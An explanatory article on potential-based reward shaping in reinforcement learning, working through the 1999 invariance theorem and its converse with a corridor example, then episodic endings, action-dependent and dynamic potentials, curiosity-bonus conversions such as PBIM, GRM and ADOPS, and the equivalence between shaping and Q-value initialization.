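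The potential lowers both values in each row by the same amount (0, 3, 6 and 9 for positions 1 to 4), so the difference between left and right stays the same. The bonus changes that difference. Right still has the higher value at positions 1 to 3, but its lead shrinks as the agent approaches the goal, and at position 4 left has the higher value.

### Policies that are not quite optimal

A learning algorithm rarely finds an optimal policy, so a guarantee about optimal policies alone would be of limited use. Fortunately the same proof works for any fixed policy π. Replace the best next action with whatever action π takes, and the result is $V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$, where the dash marks the shaped reward. If J(π) is the expected return of the policy over all the places a run might start, then

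$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The last term depends on where runs start and on the potential, but not on π, so the expected return of every policy shifts by the same constant. A policy that comes within some margin of the best possible return on the shaped reward therefore comes within the same margin on the task reward. Any change of policy that raises one return raises the other by the same amount, so an agent cannot do well on the shaped reward at the expense of the task.

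Suppose an agent at position 4 steps back once before it enters the goal. It earns 8.1 instead of 10 on the task reward and −0.9 instead of 1 on the shaped reward, a loss of 1.9 in both cases. Shaping does not preserve the ratios between returns. The agent earned 81 percent of the best possible return on the task reward, but a percentage has no useful meaning for its shaped return, which is negative.

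Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this to agents that choose at random but favour better actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. A is the action's optimal *advantage*, which is its optimal Q-value minus the optimal value of the state. Potential-based shaping lowers both values by Φ(s), so the advantages and the policy stay the same.

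Potential-based shaping prevents a designer from introducing a new error through the bonus, but it cannot repair an error in the task reward. It preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the designer started with. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus to the points in CoastRunners, the returns from circling in the lagoon and from finishing the race would have shifted by the same constant, so circling would still have outscored finishing by exactly the same margin.

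### Rescaling, and a link to utility theory

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, so the order of the policies stays the same and the optimal policies remain optimal. A negative c would reverse the order, and c = 0 would make all policies equally good. A designer can combine the two safe changes by training on cR + F, for any positive c and any potential-based F.

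The size of the potential doesn't affect which policy is best either, because multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential. If the corridor's potential were 0, 300, 600 and 900, entering the goal from position 4 would be worth −890 and shuttling −900. The gap would still be 10, even though the shaping rewards would be much larger than the reward for the task. The bonus for steps right, by contrast, was safe only below 2.68. No potential can change which policy is best, but a badly chosen one can slow learning.

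Unlike shaping, rescaling the reward changes how often a Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, though the optimal policy stays the same. At position 4, stepping left has an advantage of −1.9 and stepping right an advantage of 0, so with β = 1 the agent steps left about 13 percent of the time. If the designer doubles every reward, the advantage of stepping left becomes −3.8 and the agent steps left about 2 percent of the time.

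Ng and colleagues describe rescaling as familiar from utility theory, which represents preferences by numbers. There, the utilities u and cu + d represent the same preferences over gambles for any positive c and any d. Skalse and colleagues prove the matching result for MDPs in their 2023 paper. In an MDP, the return of a run is its utility, and a gamble is a set of possible runs with a probability for each. Two reward functions give the same preferences over all such gambles exactly when one can be turned into the other by rescaling, which supplies the c, and potential-based shaping, which supplies the d, apart from arbitrary changes to the reward for steps that can never happen.

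To preserve preferences over gambles between runs, the potential must have the same value in every state where a run can begin. Suppose that runs in the corridor can begin at position 1 or position 4. A direct run from position 4 is worth 10 and one from position 1 is worth 7.29. With the potential from before, the run from position 4 is worth 1 and the run from position 1 is still worth 7.29, which reverses their order. Someone who bets on runs would care about that, but the agent never gets to choose between runs that begin in different states, so any potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

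### When there is no discounting

The proof used a discount factor below 1 to make the last term of the sum vanish and to ensure that the Bellman equation has a single solution. Many tasks with a natural end use γ = 1, and Ng and colleagues need extra conditions for them. The MDP must have an end state that the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward. Every policy must reach that end state with probability 1 from every state. The potential of the end state must also be zero for the Q-values to fall by exactly Φ(s).

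The condition on the potential does not restrict the designer. At γ = 1, only differences between potentials matter, so the designer can subtract the end state's potential from every state's potential, which makes the end state's potential zero.

The corridor does not meet the requirement that every policy eventually end the run. An agent that always steps left never reaches the goal, and neither does one that moves back and forth between positions 3 and 4. Without discounting, the second agent's shaping rewards are −3, 3, −3, 3 and so on, so their running total alternates between −3 and 0 and never settles on a value that can be compared with the value of entering the goal. One remedy is to give every step a small chance, say 1 percent, of ending the run. Every policy then finishes eventually, and the theorem applies again.

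### Why no other bonus is always safe

So far the argument shows that potential-based shaping is enough to protect the optimal policies. The converse says that it is also necessary, and a tiny MDP proves it. Let γ = 1 and suppose that the shaping reward F depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. From a state s₁, one action leads straight to the end. Another leads to a second state, s₂, and from there the only way on is to the end. Compare the shaping reward on the two routes:

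$$\Delta = F(s_1, s_2) + F(s_2, \text{end}) - F(s_1, \text{end})$$

The detour collects more shaping reward than the direct route if Δ is positive, and less if Δ is negative. In either case, adding the shaping reward changes the best policy when the task reward is Δ/2 for taking the direct route and zero for anything else.

Under the task reward, the direct route earns Δ/2 more than the detour. Shaping adds Δ more to the detour than to the direct route, so under the shaped reward the detour earns Δ/2 more. Shaping therefore reverses the agent's preference whenever Δ is nonzero. If Δ is positive, the agent takes the detour when it should go straight to the end. A negative Δ causes the opposite mistake.

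One example is a bonus of 3 for any move to the right, however long. Suppose s₁, s₂ and the end lie in a row from left to right. The detour takes two moves and collects a bonus of 6, while the direct route takes one long move and collects 3, so Δ = 3. The task reward for the direct route is then 1.5. With the bonus, the direct route is worth 4.5 and the detour 6, so the agent takes the detour. Unlike the shuttling agent, it never visits the same place twice. Avoiding loops is therefore not enough to make a bonus safe, because an agent can also earn extra by splitting a journey into more moves.

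A shaping reward that is safe in every MDP must have Δ = 0 for every choice of s₁ and s₂. Rearranged, this says

$$F(s_1, s_2) = F(s_1, \text{end}) - F(s_2, \text{end})$$

If we define Φ(s) as −F(s, end) and set the potential of the end state to zero, the equation becomes F(s₁, s₂) = Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is the potential-based form at γ = 1. We can therefore use the test for unsafe bonuses to recover the potential of any bonus that passes it.

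Two cases remain. The first is a step that leads from a state back to itself. Here we can replace the detour with an action that is equally likely to stay put or go to the end. An agent that keeps choosing this action stays put once on average, so it collects F(s, s) more than it would on the direct route. The same argument with half the difference then shows that F(s, s) must be zero. The second case is a shaping reward that depends on the action. If two actions lead to the same place and one carries a higher bonus, we can give the other a slightly higher task reward, which makes it the best action without shaping but not with it.

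Jenner and colleagues prove the converse for γ below 1 by a different route. Suppose that F is safe for every task reward. It must then be safe when the task reward is zero everywhere. Under a reward of zero all policies are optimal, so they must all be optimal when F is the only reward. In an MDP where each action has a certain outcome, this means that every run from a given state collects the same total of F. Call that total −Φ(s). It equals the shaping reward for the next step plus γ times the total from the state after it:

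$$-\Phi(s) = F(s, a, s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$$

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Designers can use the proof to check a bonus by treating it as the only reward and asking whether any policy does better than another. No policy does if the bonus is potential-based. With the bonus for steps right, walking along the corridor earns more than bumping into the wall at position 1, so the bonus must be unsafe for some task.

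### Failing somewhere, not everywhere

The converse establishes only that a bonus without a potential fails in some MDP, with transitions and a task reward chosen to make it fail. The same bonus may be harmless in the designer's MDP. In the corridor, for example, a bonus of 2 does no harm, because entering the goal from position 4 is worth 12 and shuttling is worth about 9.5.

But changing the goal reward or the discount factor can make the same bonus unsafe, even in the same corridor. If the designer lowers the reward for the goal from 10 to 5, entering is worth 7 and the agent shuttles. If the reward stays at 10 but the discount factor rises to 0.99, shuttling is worth about 99. A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in both cases, provided that the designer computes F with the same discount factor the agent uses.

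Ng and colleagues' converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Real designers know more. Someone building a maze on a grid, for example, knows that the agent can only move to a neighbouring square, even before deciding where the walls go. Jenner and colleagues show that with this sort of knowledge, potential-based shaping is still the only kind that is safe for every task reward, as long as there are what they call *distinguishing actions*. This means that if the agent might go from a state to either of two others, different actions must be able to lead to each.

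Knowing the task reward as well does help. Skalse and colleagues' 2023 paper describes every change that preserves the optimal policies of a single, fully specified MDP, and potential-based shaping is only a small part of the list. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s, a, s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

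for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Here Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value. The designer can choose it freely, and can then make the wrong actions as costly as they like.

In the corridor, for instance, the designer could subtract 5 points for every step left. No potential produces that penalty, but it is harmless because stepping left is never optimal there. If the goal had a locked door and the key were at position 1, an agent at position 3 would need to take two steps left to reach the key and then four steps right to enter the goal. After discounting, the goal would be worth about 5.9 and the penalties would total 9.5, so the agent would not fetch the key.

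The same paper describes another harmless change, which depends on the exact probabilities. The vacuum cleaner had a 90 percent chance of getting past the rug, so a designer could add 1 point for getting across and subtract 9 for getting stuck. These average out to zero, so every Q-value stays the same. On a different rug that catches the vacuum 20 percent of the time, the same adjustment lowers its reward by 1 point per attempt on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions in a new environment differ from the old ones, a change of this kind that left the Q-values unchanged in the old environment can give the actions any average reward at all in the new one.

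These wider changes are of little use for training, because a designer applying the condition with Ψ must already know which actions are optimal, which is what the agent is supposed to learn. Potential-based shaping doesn't require this knowledge, so it is more practical even in a single task where many other bonuses would happen to work. A designer may know more than which moves are possible but less than the whole MDP, and Jenner and colleagues leave open how much a designer would need to know before other bonuses became safe.

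## Where does the guarantee stop, and how far has it been extended?

The corridor has a single goal, and the goal's potential is zero. Many tasks can end in more than one way. A chess game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, and a walking robot can reach its destination or fall over. If the endings have different potentials, shaping can change which one the agent prefers.

### Runs that can end in several ways

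Put a second exit next to position 4, worth 8 points, beside the goal worth 10. An agent at position 4 should enter the goal. Now suppose that the designer's potential function assigns 5 to the exit and 0 to the goal. Position 4 has a potential of 9 and γ is 0.9, so the shaped rewards are

$$\text{exit: } 8 + 0.9 \times 5 - 9 = 3.5 \qquad \text{goal: } 10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 9 = 1$$

The agent takes the exit. Any potential above about 2.2 for the exit would have the same effect.

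Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a starker example, with one ending worth 0 and another worth 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, the ending worth 0 has the higher shaped return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. He traces the problem to the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which is left over from the cancelling sum when a run stops after N steps. The agent's actions influence where the run ends, so this term can change the best policy.

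This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which covers runs that go on forever. If the agent stayed in the exit forever, it would earn 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 on every step. With discounting, those losses total 5, or 4.5 as seen from position 4, which cancels what the agent gained from the exit's potential when it entered. Most programs stop the run as soon as the agent reaches an ending, so the agent keeps the gain and never takes the losses.

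The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where a run ends. The exit is then worth −1 and the goal 1, which restores the original gap of 2. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final step, but found that this doesn't work. Suppose the second exit is worth 8.5 and lies beside position 2. An agent at position 2 should take it, because the goal is worth only 8.1 from there. If the designer drops only the final shaping reward, the exit is still worth 8.5, but the agent collects shaping rewards of 2.4 and 2.1 on its way to the goal, which raises the value of that longer trip to 12.39.

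Time limits also end episodes. If an agent at position 2 has only two steps left and an exit worth 3 beside it, it should take the exit, because the goal is three steps away. With ordinary shaping, however, the exit is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and walking right twice is worth 2.4 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 4.29, so the agent walks right and runs out of time with no task reward. If the potential of the state where time runs out is set to zero, walking right is worth −3 and the agent takes the exit. Grześ notes that the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it without ending there.

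This rule assumes that the return stops at the time limit. Some learning algorithms treat the limit as an interruption and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. That estimate already contains the cancelling term, so in this case the state should keep its potential.

Even adding the same number to every reward can go wrong for this reason. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. This is safe if runs never end, but a state that ends a run must have a potential of zero. If we add 2 points to every step in the original corridor, entering the goal from position 4 is worth 12, while wandering forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the agent never finishes.

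With several agents, a nonzero potential at an ending can create a new *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Grześ shows this in a two-step game. The first agent can choose a safe branch that gives a reward of 9, or a risky branch that gives 10 if the two agents then pick matching actions and −10 if they don't. No equilibrium leads to the −10 outcome, because the first agent could switch to the safe branch. A large enough potential on that outcome makes strategies that lead to it an equilibrium.

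### Advice about actions, and potentials that change

A potential assigned to states can express "position 4 is promising" but not "when the pole leans right, push right". In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well:

$$F(s, a, s', a') = \gamma\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, so the shaping reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on the step. The terms still cancel, but the Q-value of each action now falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state.

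At position 4 of the original corridor, stepping left has a Q-value of 8.1 and stepping right 10. Suppose the advice gives stepping right a potential of 3 and stepping left 0. The shaped Q-values are 8.1 for left and 7 for right, so an agent that picks the larger one steps left, the opposite of what the adviser wanted. The method is safe only if the agent adds the potential back to the shaped Q-value and picks the action that maximises Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

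Designers may also want to revise a potential during training, as they or the learning algorithm find out which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. If the agent enters position 3 while its potential is 6, and the designer raises it to 8 before the agent leaves, the program must subtract 6 on the way out. If the program subtracted 8, the agent would lose 2 points that it never received.

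### Turning any reward into a potential

Both extensions still require someone to supply a potential, and advice doesn't always come in that form. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an adviser who wants to encourage the same action in two states. If the adviser gives that action a potential of 1 in both states, and the action leads from one state to the other, then without discounting the shaping reward for that step is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action gets no encouragement.

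They proposed letting the adviser write an ordinary bonus, R†, and having the program learn a potential that reproduces it. Alongside its usual Q-values, the program learns a second set of values, Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies its own Bellman equation, which rearranges to

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s', a')] - \Phi(s, a) = R^\dagger(s, a)$$

The left side is the average shaping reward for Φ, so the agent receives the adviser's bonus on average. Since the potential changes during learning, the method combines the extensions of 2003 and 2012. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the Q-values would fall by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training. They concluded that if Φ starts at zero, there is nothing to add back and the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped Q-value.

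They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid, with the start in the top left corner, the goal in the bottom right, and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. When they added the bonus directly, the agent got worse as it learned to go in a loop, much like the bicycle. With the converted bonus, it learned faster than an agent without advice.

The method seemed to deliver any bonus at full strength without ever changing the best policy. This was suspicious because, by the converse of the 1999 theorem, a bonus that isn't potential-based must change the best policy in some MDP. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The calculation adds up the shaping rewards from the beginning of training, so Φ₀ is the right correction only for the first action. For an action at a later time t, the sum starts at t and leaves −Φₜ(s,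 a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

The 2015 experiments had used only good advice, which couldn't reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid and gave the agent a bonus for moving away from the goal. With the original method, the agent never settled on the best policy, even when they made it explore more, but it did once they added Φₜ back.

When they reversed the advice so that it pointed towards the goal, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Because the program learns Φ from the negative of the bonus, Φ becomes more and more negative for the recommended actions. Adding back the latest value of Φ therefore subtracts more from those actions than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

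Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only and Φ separately, and chooses the action that maximises

$$Q(s, a) - \xi\,\Phi(s, a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each run until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, so bad advice can delay learning but can't change the final policy. PIES learned the best policy despite bad advice, and it sped up learning when the advice was good.

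Choosing how fast to reduce ξ is harder than the guarantee suggests. In the small grid, the researchers tried several speeds and reported the best ones, which removed bad advice after 5 runs and good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the speed this way.

### Curiosity bonuses

When rewards are very rare, researchers often add a bonus for exploring, such as one for reaching states that the agent has seldom visited or can't yet predict. Such bonuses can distract an agent, as happened with the moving water and flowers in Pokémon. In another experiment, an agent in a simulated maze got stuck in front of a screen showing random images because it could never learn to predict them. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover these bonuses because they depend on the agent's whole history, not just on a single step.

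Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a simple conversion, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its curiosity bonuses Fₙ as usual until the last step of the run, when the program takes them all back. For a run of N steps, the shaping reward on the last step is

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

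The negative exponents make up for discounting. If γ is 0.9 and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step run, the deduction on the last step is 3.72. Discounted back to the start, the deduction and the three bonuses are each worth 2.71 in total.

The method requires that runs end and that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later. Most curiosity bonuses meet the second condition, but rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence an agent's future actions could have, generally don't.

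Although the bonuses always cancel, they can still help while the agent is learning. The agent receives each bonus immediately but the deduction only at the end, and many learning algorithms need a lot of experience to connect the deduction with the earlier steps. In the meantime, the bonuses encourage exploration. The large deduction can also make states near the end of a run look bad at first, so the researchers offer a version that subtracts the average bonus from each step, which brings the expected deduction close to zero.

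Later that year, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) described generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the program take back each bonus at any later step, as long as it takes back the full amount exactly once. For instance, a designer can set a delay of D steps, after which the program deducts γ⁻ᴰ times the bonus. In two small test environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, both methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases the agent learned faster.

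The results did not hold on Montezuma's Revenge, a harder Atari game in which random play almost never scores. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested PBIM, GRM and PIES on it, and none did better than an ordinary curiosity bonus with no guarantee. Long runs may partly explain PBIM's result. At γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 given at the start of a 1,000-step run means deducting about 23,000 at the end.

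PBIM and GRM both require that the total bonus an agent can expect not depend on its next action. ADOPS, the 2025 paper's own method, lets the total differ between actions and adjusts the bonus only when the difference would change which action is best. At position 4, stepping left is worth 8.1 and stepping right is worth 10. If a curiosity bonus adds 1.5 to the value of stepping left and nothing to stepping right, left is still worse at 9.6, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. If the bonus adds 3 instead, left would be worth 11.1, so ADOPS reduces the bonus until left is worth slightly less than 10.

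ADOPS outperformed the ordinary curiosity bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. But its proof starts from an ideal version that uses the task's true Q-values, and a real agent has only estimates. Early in training those estimates can be badly wrong, particularly in a game where the agent has hardly ever scored, so the adjustment may protect the wrong action until the estimates improve. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review, compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods and treats the relationship between adaptation speed and learning stability as unresolved.

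### Which other changes are safe?

The condition with Ψ describes every safe change to the reward function of a single, fully known task. It is one entry in a longer catalogue by Skalse and colleagues, in which the allowed changes depend on what the designer wants to keep the same.

| What must stay the same | Changes to the reward that are allowed |
|---|---|
| The Q-values | Any change that keeps the average reward of each action in each state |
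| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | The same changes, and potential-based shaping |
| The return of every possible run from a starting state | Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero in all starting states, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
| Preferences over gambles between such runs | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, positive rescaling, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
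| The set of optimal policies | Any change that satisfies the condition with Ψ |

The last row allows far more than the others. If Ψ is zero everywhere in the corridor, the condition permits a reward of 0 for every step right, including the step into the goal, and −1 for every step left. The 10 points for the goal are gone, but the optimal policy is still to walk right from every position. This reward encodes the solution rather than the task, so if the goal were moved to the left end of the corridor, an agent following the reward would still walk right.

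This freedom also limits what anyone can infer about a reward from good behaviour. Even someone who knew all the optimal policies couldn't tell the original corridor reward from the one without a goal. Watching an optimal agent act reveals even less, because the agent never enters some states. If the corridor had a side room that the agent always passed by, the rewards inside could be almost anything, as long as entering the room never became worthwhile.

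ADOPS estimates the optimal actions during training instead of requiring them in advance. This makes the wider class of safe bonuses usable in practice, but the guarantee now depends on the quality of the estimates, whereas the earlier guarantee holds for any potential function.

### The original reward has to be right

These methods are no better than ordinary potential-based shaping at repairing an error in the task reward. Müller and Kudenko discuss tasks in which every step earns the same reward, including the step that ends the run. Suppose each step in the corridor costs 1 point, the goal earns nothing extra, and a pit that also ends the run replaces the wall at position 1. From position 1, jumping into the pit costs 1 point and walking to the goal costs 3.44 after discounting, so the optimal policy is to jump.

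No potential that is zero at both endings can change this, because it shifts the value of both routes by the same amount. A designer could break that rule and give the goal a potential of 5, which adds 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28 to the longer route. Walking to the goal would then have a return of −0.16, and the agent would do what the designer wanted. The leftover term that caused the error at the start would help here only because it acts as an extra reward for reaching the goal.

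The methods that convert arbitrary bonuses would also cancel a useful correction to the task reward. If OpenAI had given the boat in CoastRunners a large bonus for each new stretch of the course, PBIM would subtract the bonus at the end of the run, PIES would phase it out, and ADOPS would reduce it as soon as it made racing more valuable than circling. Forbes and colleagues state that their work is mainly for situations in which the task reward is precisely known, and shaping theory includes no test of whether that reward is right.

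## Does potential-based shaping make learning faster?

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so any benefit has to come during training. A learning algorithm starts with poor estimates of what each action is worth, and those estimates determine what the agent tries next. If every Q-value starts at zero in the corridor with 10 points at the goal, an agent without shaping learns nothing until it happens to enter the goal. Ordinary Q-learning, which corrects one estimate after each step, then changes only the estimate for stepping right from position 4. If every later run goes straight to the goal, the estimate for position 1 first changes on the fourth run. With the potential 0, 3, 6 and 9, the first step right from position 1 earns 2.7 points immediately.

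### A potential that contains the answer

In principle, the most helpful potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the value of each state under an optimal policy. In the corridor, its values are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, with zero at the goal. If Φ = V*, the agent earns a shaped reward of 0 for every step right and loses between 0.73 and 1.9 for every step left. It no longer has to look ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is the optimal one.

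Parr makes the same point with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. Starting with all values at zero, value iteration needs four rounds to compute the corridor's values. With Φ = V*, the optimal values of the shaped task are all zero, so one round is enough.

A designer who knew V* would not need to train anything, but an approximation can still help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Westenbroek and colleagues took a value function from a simulation and used it to train real hardware with a discount factor of zero, so that the learner considered only the next reward. They had to raise the discount factor again when the value function was too inaccurate.

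### The grid worlds of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested approximations of this kind on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. At each step, the agent chose one of four directions. It moved in that direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting.

Away from the edges, an agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, since the random moves cancel on average. The remaining cost is therefore roughly the distance divided by 0.8, which suggests the potential

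$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the goal}}{0.8}$$

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. Getting one square closer raises this potential by 1.25, so the step earns 0.25 after its cost, and a step away from the goal loses 2.25. An attempt to move towards the goal earns 0 on average, just as the right action does when Φ = V*. The researchers also tried half this potential, which gives the same advice at half the strength.

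In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide there, so the potential counted subgoals instead:

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 comes from assuming the agent is halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 40, reaching each flag raises the potential by 8. A third potential refined this estimate.

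The agents learned faster with shaping. But the researchers had chosen tasks in which a short calculation gives a good approximation of V*, so the experiments couldn't show how much a rougher guess would help. Laud and DeJong observed in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) that the 1999 paper, like other work on shaping, showed faster learning without explaining which shaping rewards would speed learning up and which would slow it down.

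Their explanation uses the *reward horizon*, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it receives accurate feedback. They designed an algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with this horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. In the corridor with Φ = V*, the horizon is one step.

Laud and DeJong also varied the delay of the shaping reward in a simulated walking task. Without shaping, ordinary Q-learning took 7,000 episodes to reach an average distance of 11 metres. It took 4,500 when the shaping reward arrived every fifteen actions, 2,700 when it arrived every five, and 1,400 when it arrived after every action. Prompt feedback clearly helped, but they did not use only potential-based rewards, so some of the gain could have come from shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

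### Shaping as a choice of starting values

In the same year, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed exactly what a potential does to a Q-learner. He compared two learners. One starts with the Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate by a fraction α of the error

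$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where r is the reward the learner received.

Suppose the Q-values of the two learners have changed by the same amounts so far, which is certainly true at the start. Write ΔQ for the change. The first learner's error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q_0(s', a') + \Delta Q(s', a')\big) - Q_0(s, a) - \Delta Q(s, a)$$

The second learner's reward is only r, but its Q-values include the potential. Its maximum over the next actions is larger by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to the error, and its current estimate is larger by Φ(s), which the formula subtracts. Its error therefore equals the first learner's, so both change their estimates by the same amount. By induction, this holds for every update as long as the two learners have the same experiences.

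In the corridor example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the discount factor is 0.9, and each learner's first step is right from position 2. The shaped learner's estimates start at zero, so its error equals its shaping reward, 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. The other learner receives no reward, but its estimates start at the potentials, 3 for position 2 and 6 for position 3, so its error is also 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4.

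The learners also have the same experiences, on average, if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state. Wiewiora calls such rules *advantage-based*. They include Boltzmann selection, the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and ε-greedy, which does the same except for an occasional random action. The potential adds the same number to every Q-value in a state, so the differences stay the same. A rule that chose actions with probabilities proportional to their Q-values would not qualify. With Q-values of 1 and 2, it would pick the better action two times in three, but adding 3 to both would lower that to five times in nine.

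The result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from successive estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that it also holds with several agents. It does not hold if the potential changes during training. For a fixed potential and a table of Q-values, Wiewiora advised starting the table at Φ instead of using shaping rewards. Shaping remains useful when there are too many states for a table, because nobody can set each starting value separately.

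### Starting too low

The equivalence makes a bad potential easier to recognise, because it amounts to bad starting Q-values. Wiewiora warned that an agent whose Q-values start below their optimal values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. If the Q-values start too high and actions are deterministic, the time is only polynomial.

Suppose the corridor had 20 positions and every step left sent the agent back to position 1. Q-values that start at zero stay there until the first success, so a greedy agent that breaks ties at random must happen to step right 20 times in a row, which takes about two million steps on average. If the Q-values start at 10 instead, each action that fails to reach the goal loses value when the agent tries it, so the agent moves on to actions it has tried less.

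In the 1999 grid, each step loses a point, so all the true values are negative and initial estimates of zero are already optimistic. Shaping with the full potential starts the agent's estimates near the true values, while shaping with half the potential gives the agent some guidance and keeps its estimates high.

Some algorithms require this sort of optimism. In *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted shaping to learners that build a model of the environment. For one such learner, R-max, *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model based RL* requires an admissible potential, which usually means one that never understates the true value.

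### Adding a constant to the potential

Even Φ = V* can fail if the Q-values start at the wrong value. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25 × 25 grid with this potential and a reward only at the goal. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 soon began to succeed, but took much longer to become reliable.

The first update explains the failures. If all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, an action's estimate rises after its first trial only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. In our corridor, let Φ = V* and Q₀ = −10, so the threshold is −1. Bumping into the wall at position 1 has a shaped reward of −0.73, so the estimate for this useless action rises. A greedy agent that tries it first will keep bumping into the wall, and the action's estimate will climb towards −7.29, while the estimate for stepping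 right, which the agent hasn't tried, stays at −10. Only random exploration can make the agent try something else. If Q₀ is 10, the threshold is 1 and every action's first trial lowers its estimate, so the agent has to try every action.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the run:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad b = (1 - \gamma)Q_0 - r$$

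r is the ordinary task reward for a step, and the constant adds b to the shaped reward for every step that doesn't end the run. In the corridor with Q₀ = −10, b is −1 and the constant is 10. Wiewiora's result implies that this has the same effect as starting the Q-values at 0. Bumping into the wall now lowers the estimated value of that action, as it should.

In a grid with a reward only at the goal, the researchers tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and added various constants to the potential. Only agents whose constant matched their starting value reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When each step instead gave a reward of −1, the matching constant lowered the potential by about 20 everywhere except where a run ended, where it had to stay at zero. Running out of time therefore brought a large positive shaping reward. Some agents learned very quickly, while others kept returning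 to places where time had run out before. Policy invariance still held, but it only guarantees what an agent learns with unlimited training.

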